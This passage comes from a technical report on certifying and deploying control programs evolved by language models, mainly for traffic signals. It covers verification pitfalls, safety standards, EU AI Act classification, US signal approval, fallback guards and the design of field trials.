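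The three failed cases among the verified programs match one faulty program that failed under all three of its test conditions. A gripper had to release a part onto a receiver, and a sensor signaled when the receiver had the part. The language model misinterpreted the sensor and wrote code that waited for this signal before opening the gripper. The model's properties contained the same mistake, so the code satisfied them, but the gripper held the part for all 1,600 scans.

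A signal program could fail in the same way. The language model in *EvoSignal* once described a threshold of 6 as six decisions, although the code compared it with seconds. If the same model had also written the property and the translation of its inputs, a verifier might have accepted the error. Someone who knows the equipment should write the properties from the sensor documentation, preferably before seeing the code. The team should then test the verified program with simulated equipment, since the gripper's proof allowed the sensor reading to change at any time and did not model how a part reaches the receiver.

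Kim and colleagues also point out that verifiers may check different things. In their version of another system, LLM4PLC, the model checker examined the language model's plan rather than the final program. An agency should ask which file the tool checked and compare that file's digital fingerprint with that of the installed file.

### What readable code makes possible

In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) claim that people can review, audit and certify a 59-line evolved program in ways they can't with a neural network of 10,000 parameters. However, they did not formally verify any property of their program or put it through certification. The program successfully landed a simulated spacecraft in 70 percent of attempts, compared with 60 percent for the neural network, although its average score was lower (144 versus 214).

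In the published excerpt, the code fires a side engine near the ground whenever the craft is more than 0.1 units off centre. It has no exception for a craft that has already landed, so the engine might keep firing after touchdown. The full program has rules for leg contact that may prevent this. Because the code is readable, a reader can spot the possible problem in a minute, but needs the complete code and a progress property to determine whether it occurs.

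The same is true of EvoSignal. Anyone can use its published formulas and a calculator to find the 17-minute wait, which would be impossible with a neural network's weights. Yet the study describes the travel-time program's capped bonus as a design feature and doesn't mention that a car could wait indefinitely. The steel programs were also readable, and their developers had an automatic audit, but the stall appeared only when they ran the best program on unfamiliar jobs.

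Readable code probably makes certification easier, because an assessor can trace a failure to a line, state a property about it and check the repair. None of these studies measured how much time this saves or whether assessors catch more faults. An agency should therefore give a vendor little credit for readability alone, and ask for the list of properties, the input ranges, the checks that timed out and the results of tests on the verification tool.

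## Meeting standards and law, and controlling later changes

Good test results do not give anyone permission to change a traffic signal. The signal's owner has to accept the program, and other people may have to approve it too. None of the main standards and laws deals specifically with evolved control programs, so the team has to work out how each one applies. A typical list of people to satisfy looks like this:

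| Who | What they need to know | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the signal (city, county or state) | The program improves service and stays within the agency's limits | Requirements, test report, known limits |
| Engineer responsible for the timing | Clearance, minimum green and pedestrian times are correct | Timing calculations, property list |
| Independent safety assessor, where a contract or national rules require one | No fault in the program can defeat the protection against conflicting greens | Hazard analysis, assurance case, tool records |
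| Cybersecurity staff | Nobody can tamper with the code, its updates or its data | Network diagram, list of software components |
| EU market surveillance authority, if the program counts as high-risk AI | The provider has met the AI Act's requirements | Technical documentation, declaration of conformity |

### What a safety integrity level demands

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions that rely on electronics and software. A safety function keeps a particular danger under control, for example by switching a junction to flashing lights if two conflicting greens appear together. The standard gives each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, depending on how much risk it has to remove. For a function that works continuously, each level limits the rate of dangerous failures:

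| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Equivalent to less than one in | Failure-free hours needed to show this by testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | below 10⁻⁵ | 11 years | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | below 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | below 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years | 300 million |

The last column uses the rule of three at 95 percent confidence. If each simulated hour takes a minute to run, 64 processor cores would need about three days for SIL 1 and nearly 11 months for SIL 3. The result would still leave out crashes, which standard traffic simulators do not represent.

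IEC 61508 does not call for teams to establish software safety this way. Its failure rates are targets for random hardware faults, whereas software fails because of mistakes already in the code. For software, the standard instead rates development methods by how strongly it recommends them at each level. At every level it highly recommends a strongly typed language, which lets a compiler catch many errors before the program runs. From SIL 3, it also highly recommends using only a restricted part of the language.

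Python does most of these checks only when the code runs, so a team would probably have to translate an evolved Python program into something like restricted C and then repeat the tests. Translation can change how numbers are rounded, and a tiny rounding difference stalled the steel-rolling program.

The standard also calls for engineers to trace code back to requirements. This is hard for evolved code, because the search keeps a rule if the program containing it scores well, whether or not anyone asked for the rule. For example, no requirement could explain the EvoSignal rule that came from a mistake about units. The team can write a requirement for each unexplained rule, or delete the rule and retest. Writing requirements afterwards is risky, because it's easy to invent a reason for whatever the code does.

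### The language model as a development tool

IEC 61508 classifies development tools by the harm their errors could do. A text editor is in class T1 because it generates none of the code. A test tool is in T2 because it can miss a fault but cannot introduce one. A compiler is in T3 because its output becomes part of the running program.

By this definition, a language model that writes control code belongs in T3. The standard calls for evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its specification or documentation. A compiler vendor can provide this evidence by testing the compiler against the definition of the programming language, but no comparable specification determines what code a language model should return for a given prompt. If the evidence is missing, the standard requires effective measures to control failures caused by the tool's faults. For an evolved program, those measures would be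 the proofs, the tests and the runtime guard.

Someone could argue instead that the model resembles a junior programmer, whose work other people review and who doesn't need to be qualified as a tool. But under the standard, developers of safety software should be competent and accountable, and a language model can't be held accountable. On either view, most of the assurance has to come from checking the finished program.

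The simulator also needs scrutiny because its scores determine which code survives the evolutionary search. A simulator used only for testing would be in T2, but a fault in this one can cause an error in the program and then hide it during testing. This is another reason to run the final tests in a second simulator. Verification tools need similar scrutiny, as the false proofs in the steel audit showed.

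The European rail software standard, EN 50716, uses similar integrity levels and tool classes. Under ISO 26262, which covers electronics inside road vehicles, a team assesses whether a tool could introduce or miss an error, and how likely later steps are to catch it. If the team is highly confident that they would, the tool needs no separate qualification. A signal team could apply this reasoning to a language model, provided it tests the later steps by planting faults. For the signals themselves, the relevant European standards are EN 12675, on controllers, and EN 50556, on complete signal systems.

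The most practical approach is to keep the evolved program out of the safety function. IEC 61508 treats all the software in a system as safety-related unless the design prevents failures in the non-safety software from affecting the safety functions. If separate hardware prevents conflicting greens and short yellows, the assessor can concentrate on that hardware and its independence from the evolved program. The agency still has to limit long waits, which this approach doesn't address.

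### ISO/IEC work on AI and functional safety

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, classifies uses of AI by their connection to a safety function. One category covers AI used only during development, where the resulting function can make decisions automatically. An evolved program inside a safety function would fit this category. Other categories cover AI outside the safety function that either affects safety indirectly or is separated enough to have no effect on it.

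An evolved signal program could affect safety indirectly even behind a guard. Each forbidden phase change it requests is another chance for the guard to fail, so the validation report should include the number of blocked commands.

TR 5469 gives guidance but sets no requirements. A follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them, and a team should check its current status before citing it in a contract. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, so it doesn't apply directly to a roadside cabinet.

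### The EU's high-risk category

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk, including safety components used in running road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for purposes such as optimising performance or making a service more efficient does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

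Most evolved signal programs aim to reduce delay, so their classification depends mainly on what happens if they fail. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give these examples:

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Traffic analysis that does not directly change the signals |
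| Water | AI pressure sensor; prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | None given |
| Gas | None given | Predicting when a pipeline needs maintenance |
| Heating | None given | Patrol robots that can only detect problems |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand; warning operators of a possible outage |

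EvoSignal's programs, which choose the next phase directly, resemble the high-risk traffic example. Wang and colleagues' program calculates a fixed plan, so it may fall outside the high-risk category if an engineer must approve each plan before it takes effect.

The draft is somewhat inconsistent about signals. It excludes systems that only optimise performance, and it requires assessors to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. An agency with an independent guard could therefore argue that its evolved program is not a safety component. But the draft also describes an intelligent traffic control system whose malfunction could cause gridlock, obstruct ambulances or make crashes more likely at busy junctions. A guard that blocks conflicting greens would not prevent gridlock, so the agency's argument is plausible but far from certain to succeed.

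The vendor's description of the program also affects whether it is classified as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a vendor can't avoid the high-risk category by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them elsewhere. A vendor that advertises faster ambulances would therefore find it hard to claim that its program only improves efficiency.

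According to the European Commission, the infrastructure category applies only to systems used by organisations that a member state has designated as critical. Two cities could therefore run identical code under different rules. A designated operator that wants to keep its status confidential can require compliance in its purchasing documents.

Both drafts date from May 2026, before the new definition took effect, and neither is binding. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission promised final guidelines by the end of the year.

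### Dates and duties

As of December 2026, the high-risk duties do not yet apply. Under the amended Act, they start on 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure category and on 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products covered by certain EU safety laws. A system already in service on the relevant date must comply only if its design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities, which would include most city signals in this category, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

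A provider of high-risk AI needs a risk management process, a quality management system, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for users, human oversight, and evidence of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For the infrastructure category, the provider normally assesses its own compliance, without an outside certification body.

The European Union also adjusted its data rules so that the main data-quality requirements apply only to testing data when developers do not train an AI model. An evolutionary search usually leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so these requirements would probably cover the scenarios used for testing but not those used in the search, unless an authority regards the search itself as a kind of training.

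Providers that follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared. A team starting now therefore has to interpret most of the requirements itself.

### Is a fixed evolved program an "AI system"?

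The high-risk rules apply only if the program is an AI system. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as decisions. A system can meet this definition whether or not it adapts after installation.

The argument against classing the installed program as an AI system is that it only follows written rules. If an engineer had written the same 60 lines, they would be ordinary software. The Act's introductory text excludes systems based on rules defined solely by people, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition also exclude classical heuristics and basic data processing. Language models now write a great deal of ordinary software, and it would be strange to class every payroll program they helped to write as an AI system.

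There are also good arguments that it is an AI system. People did not define the rules alone, because the search selected them by their performance in simulated traffic. That is more like training than like asking a language model to code a rule an engineer has already chosen. A fixed program can still be AI, as a neural network with frozen weights clearly is. Under the 2025 guidelines, the inference can take place while developers are building the system. The July 2026 amendment also has a code for AI systems "based on search and optimisation", but the code is meant to describe what certification bodies are competent to assess, and it may refer to systems that search while they are running.

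The engineer's involvement could matter. If an engineer studies Wang and colleagues' program, decides that a 240-second maximum cycle is acceptable, and changes that number in the old controller, the new rule is arguably a human choice inspired by a search. That argument is much harder to make for an EvoSignal program with dozens of interacting weights.

The arguments for treating such a program as an AI system seem somewhat stronger than the arguments against, but no official guidance settles the question, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. An agency that expects to operate an evolved program after December 2027 should probably plan as though the Act applies, since it needs most of the documents the Act requires for its own approval anyway.

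The AI Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, along with their output (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A simulation study can rely on this exemption, but a city that uses the resulting program to run its signals cannot.

### Approval for signals in the United States

FHWA publishes the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, the national standard for signs, markings and signals. The current eleventh edition dates from December 2023. States adopt it directly, adopt it with their own supplement, or use a state manual that substantially conforms to it.

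The manual mainly governs what road users see. It leaves agencies considerable freedom in choosing green times but restricts the intervals between greens. For example, yellow should normally last between 3 and 6 seconds, and its length must not vary from cycle to cycle within the same timing plan. An evolved program that adjusted the yellow each cycle according to the queue would break this rule, even if it scored well.

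An agency needs FHWA's permission to experiment before using a device or display that departs from the manual. A program that only chooses among normal phases should not need this permission. However, if federal highway money pays for the project, regulations require a systems engineering analysis that includes requirements, a comparison of alternatives and test procedures.

State and local agencies handle most of the detailed approval. Florida, for example, keeps a list of approved signal equipment, and Pennsylvania's transport department issues permits for signals that municipalities own. A new program may therefore need a revised permit even if the lights and cabinet stay the same. The team should ask early whether approval of a controller covers any code installed on it, because a program that replaces the controller's normal phase selection may invalidate that approval.

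### Government guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and several partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and networks that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, confirm that they need it, set up governance and testing, and make sure people can oversee the system and take control. They also warn against letting language models make safety decisions in operational technology.

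The guidance concentrates on machine learning, language models and AI agents, so some of it doesn't apply to fixed code. An evolved program has no prompt for an attacker to manipulate and no remote model that could change suddenly. But the team still has to protect the search computer, the software libraries and the route code takes to the cabinet. The team can export traffic data from the control network for a search without giving the search computer a permanent connection back into it.

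### The evidence file

An evidence file should let someone outside the team reconstruct what happened. It should contain:

- the requirements, score formula and pass marks, with dates showing that the team set them before the search
- the exact versions of the language models and search software, their settings, and the full text of every prompt and response
- the ancestry of the winning program, with each parent, edit and score
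- every search run, including abandoned ones
- every test scenario, with its random seed, software versions and result
- every failure, with its cause, repair and retest
- the known limits, such as untested weather or the detectors the program needs
- the installed file and its digital fingerprint

Lei and colleagues built much of this record-keeping into SignalClaw. The system logs every generation, test and validation failure, records each program's parent, and stores a frozen copy whenever a program beats the previous best. The log makes it possible to trace where a program came from, but it can't guarantee that a new search would produce the same program, because the language model ran at a temperature of 0.7, which makes its answers vary. Lei and colleagues' claim that the system provides complete reproducibility is therefore too strong.

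Prompts need careful records. In Siboni and colleagues' searches, the prompt included the source code of the simulated mill and its scoring function, and when a conversation grew too long, a language model replaced the older messages with a summary. A prompt template alone would not show the input the model had received before it wrote the winning program.

Scores can also depend on the simulator's version, so Siboni and colleagues published a list of every software package they used, with version numbers. Failed runs also belong in the file. In the tests on unfamiliar jobs, Siboni and colleagues excluded five simulations in which programs crashed under conditions outside the audited range. They disclosed this clearly, but an agency should normally count a crash as a failure, since a real controller may also face such conditions.

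### How an assurance case connects the evidence to a claim

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Without one, an assessor may receive thousands of test results with no explanation of what they show.

Here is a short example for the fixed rule, described earlier, that serves any phase that has gone six decisions without running. The claim is that every vehicle phase at the junction runs at least once every four minutes, except while an ambulance or train has priority. It depends on four supporting claims:

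| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| No phase goes more than eight decisions without running | Proof by hand, repeated with a model checker | Adding a fifth phase |
| The controller makes a decision every 30 seconds | Timed tests on the cabinet's computer | A slower computer or a longer interval |
| The rule works without detector readings | Code inspection and tests with dead detectors | An edit that skips phases with no reported vehicles |
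| The cabinet runs the code that the team checked | Matching digital fingerprints | An unrecorded change on site |

The last column is often the most useful. With five phases, the same reasoning guarantees only nine decisions, or four and a half minutes, so the claim would fail even though nobody had edited the rule. The claim also leaves out that a car at the back of a long queue may need several greens to get through.

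A safety argument can be well organized and still be wrong. A British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe. Someone outside the development team should therefore try to disprove each claim used to argue that a control program is safe.

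### What to repeat after a change

After any change, the team should work out which claims it could affect, then replace the evidence for those claims.

| Change | Evidence that usually remains valid | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New search | Requirements, simulator calibration, tests of the guard | All checks of the new program, including a final test on unseen scenarios and a field trial |
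| One-line edit | Simulator calibration, tests of the guard | Code review, static checks, proofs, all saved tests and past failures; a new final test if the edit could affect traffic |
| Changed road layout | Proofs that do not depend on the layout | Clearance and pedestrian times, calibration, scenarios, remaining proofs, comparison with a retuned baseline |
| Simulator update | Proofs about the code, field measurements | Calibration checks, then saved scenarios with both the program and the baselines |

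A new search produces a different program, even with the same prompts and settings. EvoSignal's two travel-time programs from Jinan performed very differently under extreme demand, so the approval of one program is little evidence that the next should be approved.

The size of an edit doesn't reliably predict its effect. In Wang and colleagues' study, changing one number, the maximum cycle length, produced most of the gain. Automated checks are easy enough to repeat in full after any edit, but if the final test prompted the edit, the revised program also needs to be tested on new final-test scenarios.

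Changing a road's layout can invalidate a control program's rules even when the code stays the same. For example, a rule with a threshold of 16 vehicles on the road ahead may detect severe congestion on a short road but trigger in light traffic on a longer one. The team should test the existing program on the new layout before deciding whether to run a new search.

A simulator update doesn't change the program on the street, so there's usually no need to switch it off. But if the update corrects an error that favoured the evolved program, the original evidence may no longer support the claimed gain. Testing the program in both the old and new versions of the simulator shows whether its results have changed. If the difference is large, field data can help show which version is closer to reality.

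In the EU, a change can also shift legal responsibility. According to the European Commission's draft, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system may take on the provider's duties. A city that buys a high-risk program and runs its own search to improve it could therefore become the provider. The amended Act requires the original provider to share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and to give access for testing. The city would still be safer securing the complete evidence file in the purchase contract, because the vendor may no longer exist when the city needs to change the program.

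## Installing the program and running a field trial

An evolved program can pass every test and be approved without ever having controlled a real traffic signal. Before it controls one, the team needs equipment that limits the harm from anything the tests missed. The team then needs a field trial to find out whether the gain seen in simulation also occurs on the street.

Wang and colleagues' program needs no live sensing, so an engineer can run it in an office, check the timing plan it produces and enter that plan into the existing controller. The programs in *EvoSignal* would be harder to install. They respond to live traffic, so they would need a computer in the roadside cabinet or a link to one. Most of what follows is about programs of this kind.

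### What the cabinet enforces by itself

A US signal cabinet contains a controller, which times the phases, and a separate device that checks the lights. This device is a conflict monitor in older cabinets and a malfunction management unit in newer ones. According to the U.S. Access Board, the newer unit also exchanges data with the controller. Both types measure voltages on the signal circuits, so they can catch wiring faults as well as software errors. According to MARC (2023), the planning body for the Kansas City region, the device overrides the controller and sets every signal flashing if it detects an unsafe condition.

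The monitor's check on yellow lights can miss a yellow that is too short for the road. Eberle Design's *CMU-212 Cabinet Monitor Unit Operations Manual* describes a unit that reports a fault when a yellow lasts less than about 2.7 seconds. By FHWA's formula, a level approach at 45 mph needs 4.3 seconds, so a mistaken setting of 3 seconds would pass. Technicians can also switch the check off for individual signals. The team should therefore inspect both the monitor's configuration and the controller's timings.

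Usually only the controller enforces minimum greens and pedestrian clearance times, so an evolved program should send requests to the controller, such as "stay in this phase" or "move on when you can", and never switch the lights directly. Under NEMA TS 2, the US industry standard for controllers, a command to end a green has no effect until the minimum green and any pedestrian clearance have finished, so a vendor that bypasses the controller loses this protection.

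Flashing operation is a last resort. Florida DOT requires signals to start flashing immediately after a malfunction, with no clearance interval, so a driver can lose a green without seeing a yellow. TxDOT's *Flashing Operation* recommends flashing red in every direction, so all drivers must stop and take turns. The federal manual's section on *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* requires planned changes to flashing to happen at set points in the signal sequence, but a monitor can act at any time. An evolved program that often triggers the monitor would be dangerous even if the monitor worked perfectly, so another guard should block bad requests before they reach the lights.

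### A simple controller that can take over

Engineers in aviation and other fields often pair a complicated controller with a simple one they trust. This is called a simplex architecture, a name from the work of the computer scientist Lui Sha. The complicated controller normally runs the system. A monitor compares the system's state with a list of limits and switches to the simple controller when a limit is close.

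The handover has to come early enough for the simple controller to prevent the violation. Suppose no phase may wait more than 240 seconds for a green. When the guard steps in, a pedestrian may have just started a 24-second crossing, and changing phase takes another 5 seconds. Two other phases may also be overdue, each needing 20 seconds of green and 5 seconds to change. These delays add up to 79 seconds, so the guard must take over by the time a phase has waited 161 seconds.

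A fixed-time plan is a good choice for the simple controller because it needs no detectors. The cabinet's controller can store the plan and switch to it whenever the evolved program's computer stops sending valid requests. The guard should run on separate hardware from the program because a single crash could otherwise disable both.

The team also has to decide when the evolved program gets control back. If it resumes as soon as the overdue phase has had its green, control may switch back and forth repeatedly. It is safer to keep the simple plan running for a fixed period, perhaps 30 minutes, and to require an engineer's approval before switching back after a second takeover on the same day.

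A takeover can also corrupt the program's stored history. The default program in *EvoSignal* tracks the time since it last *requested* each phase, while the version evolved for travel time tracks the time since each phase was last *active*. In the simulation, the environment carried out the requests, so the difference hardly mattered. On the street, if a guard blocked a request for a side street, the default program could treat the side street as served and reset the bonus for neglected phases. Giving the program a record of the phases that ran fixes this.

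Guards of this kind have already worked with a learned controller on a real road. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes neural networks that set speed limits on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Guards blocked limits that the highway authority would not allow, but left the networks' choices unchanged up to 98 percent of the time. A signal team should also report how often its guard leaves the program's choices unchanged. If the guard often overrides the program, the trial measures the two together, and the earlier simulations need to include the guard too.

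### Limits in simulation and on the street

The published programs ran under limits that differ from each other and from those of a real cabinet:

| | *EvoSignal* | Wang and colleagues | Lei and colleagues (SignalClaw) | US signal cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting greens | Impossible with the four phases available | Impossible with the fixed phases | Impossible with the four phases available | Controller prevents them and monitor checks the lights |
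| Yellow and all-red | 5 s yellow, no separate all-red | 3 s yellow, 1 s all-red | 3 s yellow in the fixed-time baseline | Engineer sets both for each approach |
| Minimum green | 25 s, because decisions are 30 s apart | 20 s through, 15 s left, applied by editable code | 5 s for minor turns in the fixed-time baseline | Engineer sets it and controller enforces it |
| Longest red | No limit | Follows from the cycle, which can reach 240 s | No limit | Depends on the maximum greens and how the program is connected |

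Lei and colleagues place tighter limits on the code. A checker rejects imports, function definitions and any variable or operation outside a short list, then runs the code on dummy inputs before it is used in a traffic simulation. These checks keep a program from opening files or calling outside software, but they don't limit how long a light can stay red.

*EvoSignal* also leaves right turns available at all times, which on a street could send cars across people who have a walk signal. Its 30-second decision interval can also be too short for pedestrians to finish crossing. A crossing that needs 24 seconds fits into a 25-second green, but if one needs 35 seconds, the controller would not act on the program's request to change until the crossing time had finished, and the change would start about 10 seconds late. Al Rafi and colleagues' results with late commands suggest that such delays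 can hurt performance.

### What a cabinet guard cannot catch

A conflict monitor does not register a fault when a red light lasts 20 minutes, as long as the other lights are consistent with it. The default *EvoSignal* program could therefore make a car wait 17 minutes under steady demand without triggering a fault in a standard cabinet. A guard can prevent such waits only if it has a timer for each movement, including each pedestrian crossing.

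Surtrac, an adaptive signal system from Pittsburgh, shows how such harm can go unnoticed. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers developed it, pedestrians found that they were waiting longer while cars idled less. The system's cameras mainly watched vehicles, so its data favoured them. Carnegie Mellon University's *Surtrac 2.0* describes a later upgrade, requested by the city, that coordinates traffic and walk signals to give pedestrians much more time to cross.

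An exit ramp where queues could back up onto a motorway needs its own detector. Suppose a single-lane ramp is 300 metres long, each queued car takes up 7.5 metres, and ten cars arrive every minute. With no green, the ramp fills in four minutes. A detector 200 metres from the stop line leaves room for another 13 cars, or about 80 seconds of arrivals. When the light turns green, cars start moving one after another from the front, and this start-up wave travels back at roughly 5 metres per second, so it takes 60 seconds to reach the motorway. The light therefore has to turn green within about 20 seconds of the queue reaching the detector.

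The green therefore has to start within 20 seconds of the queue reaching the detector. If a pedestrian has just started crossing elsewhere at the junction, changing phase could take 29 seconds. Moving the detector to 150 metres from the stop line gives the controller about 60 seconds. The team should also test what happens when the road beyond the junction is full, because then a green won't clear the ramp.

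### From the laboratory to the street

A program should get more control only after meeting criteria that the team wrote down beforehand. The numbers here are examples:

| Stage | What controls the street | Example criteria for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Real controller connected to a simulator | The existing controller, since the test is in a laboratory | 200 hours without a missed decision; every planted fault leads to the planned fallback |
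| 2. Shadow operation | The existing controller | Four weeks without an invalid request; detector counts match manual counts |
| 3. Supervised off-peak control | The new program, with an engineer watching | Ten days within all limits; two successful practice rollbacks |
| 4. Limited sites | Each controller on alternate days | The trial meets its pass marks for delay, longest wait and pedestrian wait |
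| 5. Wider use | The new program, a few junctions at a time | Each new group repeats short versions of stages 1 to 3 |

The first stage is hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the simulator sends simulated detector signals to a real controller, reads which lights the controller turns on, and moves the simulated cars accordingly. Engineers can unplug the network cable, freeze the program, set the clock wrong or send an invalid phase, and check that each fault leads to the right response. They should also compare the command log with one from an ordinary simulation and explain every difference. The controller runs in real time, so 200 hours of testing takes more than eight days on one unit.

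Some agencies already have a place for such tests. Under Oregon DOT's *Traffic-Signal Design Manual* (2026), signal equipment goes to a state unit for testing before installation, typically two to six months after the agency approves the plans. Any change to the components or wiring in an existing cabinet also requires a new or revised cabinet drawing, with a copy kept in the cabinet. Adding a computer to run an evolved program would probably trigger this requirement.

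In shadow operation, the new program receives live data and makes requests, but they don't change the signals. Four weeks of 30-second decisions gives about 80,000 requests to check. Shadow operation is a good way to find missing data, slow responses and detector counts unlike those in the simulator. It can't measure the new program's effect on delay, because the old controller determines the traffic in the data that both programs receive. A queue that the new program would have cleared a minute ago is still there at its next decision. The stored history can also become wrong, so the program needs the actual phases as input during this stage too. To estimate the effect on delay, the team can record the arrivals and replay them in the simulator under each controller.

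Off-peak control comes next because a mistake affects fewer people and the roads have room to recover. But controllers behave most alike in light traffic, so two weeks without problems off-peak is poor evidence of how the program will handle the evening peak. The first peak periods need the same supervision as the off-peak ones.

### When to switch back

The team should agree on rollback triggers before the program first controls a light. Some events should restore the old controller immediately:

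- the monitor starts flashing operation because of something the program did
- a driver or pedestrian waits longer than the agreed limit
- a queue reaches the last detector before a motorway or railway crossing
- the guard takes over more often than the agreed number of times in a day

If the first of these happens, the team should switch back every junction that runs the same code, since they probably all have the fault.

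Average delay needs a slower trigger because it varies from day to day. Suppose that daily mean delay has a standard deviation of 8 percent, and that the team switches back to the old controller when delay is at least 10 percent above the old average for three comparable days in a row. If the program is no worse than the old controller, any given three days have only about a 0.1 percent chance of meeting this condition. But if the program is 10 percent worse, each day has only an even chance of reaching the threshold, and the trigger takes 14 days on average to fire.

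Averaging over ten days works better. The standard deviation of a ten-day average is about 2.5 percent if the days are independent. With an alarm limit 5 percent above the old average, one ten-day block gives a false alarm about 2 percent of the time and detects a true 10 percent increase about 98 percent of the time.

A rollback can fail if nobody has maintained the old system. The old timing plan needs retuning when traffic changes, and its detectors need repairs even while the new program does not use them. Staff should practise switching to the new program and back.

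Traffic can also drift outside the conditions that the team tested. A new supermarket may double the number of drivers making a left turn that was rare during the search. Each month, the team can compare current traffic volumes and directions with those in the validation tests, and repeat the tests if the traffic no longer matches. The controller can also return to the old plan automatically whenever demand exceeds the highest level tested.

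### Alternating the two controllers

The most practical trial for a single corridor alternates the old and new controllers by day. Both then face the same roads in the same season. If s is the standard deviation of daily mean delay and δ is the change the team wants to detect, the number of days needed for each controller is roughly

n = 2 × 7.84 × s²/δ²

This is double the earlier formula for paired random seeds, because the two controllers run on different days. With s = 8 percent and δ = 5 percent, n is about 40 days per controller, so a trial run only on weekdays takes 16 weeks. Comparing the controllers on matched weekdays, such as one Tuesday and a nearby Tuesday, can shorten the trial. If the results within these pairs have a correlation of 0.5, about 20 days per controller are enough.

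Surtrac's trial in Peterborough, Ontario, is a good example of the design. According to Miovision (2023), which sells the system, the city alternated Surtrac with ordinary time-of-day plans on a 1.75-kilometre corridor for 14 days in November 2021. Surtrac ran on Monday, Wednesday, Friday and the weekend in the first week, and on Tuesday and Thursday in the second, so each controller ran once on every day of the week.

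Peak travel time fell by 30 percent westbound, from 270 to 190 seconds, and by 11 percent eastbound, from 253 to 225 seconds. A trial with seven days per controller and daily variation of 8 percent can reliably detect a change of about 13 percent or more, so the westbound gain is probably real, but the eastbound one is less certain. Miovision gives no confidence intervals. Its summary reports a 41.3 percent cut in vehicle delay, but according to the details, that figure is for westbound traffic on weekday afternoons.

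Peak delay for drivers on the side streets rose by an average of 63 percent, and it doubled at one junction. Miovision says the city expected this because the system moved green time to the busier main road. Whether the change was worthwhile overall depends on how many people used each street, which the percentages don't show. The city later approved C$1 million to expand the system to as many as 20 junctions. U.S. DOT's *The Cost to Install a Smart Signal System* (2025) puts the cost at C$46,000 to C$50,000 per junction.

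A better version of the trial would run longer and randomize the order within each pair of days. It would also switch the whole corridor at once, because each signal affects the next. The switch should happen at a quiet hour such as 3 a.m., so that neither controller starts with queues left by the other. Data from a source that neither controller uses, such as vehicle GPS records, would show delays that a faulty detector misses. Daily alternation can't give drivers time to change their routes, so only a longer trial would detect whether the new controller attracts traffic over several months.

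### Before-and-after studies

Many signal studies measure traffic under the old controller, install the new one and measure again. Surtrac's first trial used this design at nine Pittsburgh junctions. U.S. DOT's *A decentralized signal system pilot showed overall improvements* (2013) reports that drivers made timed runs along the 12 busiest routes in March 2012 and again in June. Travel time fell by 26 percent and waiting time by 41 percent, even though June had about 5 percent more traffic. But weather, school terms and roadworks can also differ between March and June, and the timed runs did not measure how long pedestrians waited.

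Before-and-after studies are especially misleading when an agency chooses its worst junctions for the trial. Some of those junctions only had an unlucky year and will improve without any help, an effect called regression to the mean. If 100 identical junctions each average five crashes a year, the worst ten in a given year will have about nine each by chance. The following year those ten will average about five, so any new controller installed there will seem to have prevented nearly half the crashes.

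Delay is less random than crash counts, but regression to the mean can affect it too. Google's Project Green Light uses AI and Google Maps data to recommend changes to existing timing plans, which city engineers can accept or reject. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports changes at 114 junctions. In the second phase of the pilot, delay fell by an average of 13.5 percent and unnecessary stops by 20 percent. The city worked with the traffic data company INRIX on the evaluation, so the results don't depend on Google alone. However, the programme targets congestion hotspots and the announcement mentions no comparison junctions, so regression to the mean may explain part of the gain.

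Comparing matched junctions helps with this problem. The agency pairs bad junctions that have similar layouts, traffic and past delay, then tosses a coin to decide which one in each pair gets the new program. If delay falls from 60 to 51 seconds at the junctions with the new program and from 58 to 55 at the others, the estimated benefit is 9 − 3 = 6 seconds. The junctions in each pair should be far enough apart that the new program doesn't send extra traffic to the comparison junction.

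As in simulation, the old timing plan needs retuning before the comparison, because new timings alone can bring large gains. U.S. DOT's *Pilot Deployment of a GPS Data-Informed Traffic Signal System in Michigan* (2026) reports up to 30 percent less delay and 40 percent fewer stops after signals were retimed using vehicle GPS data. It notes that agencies often reassess their timing plans only every two to five years.

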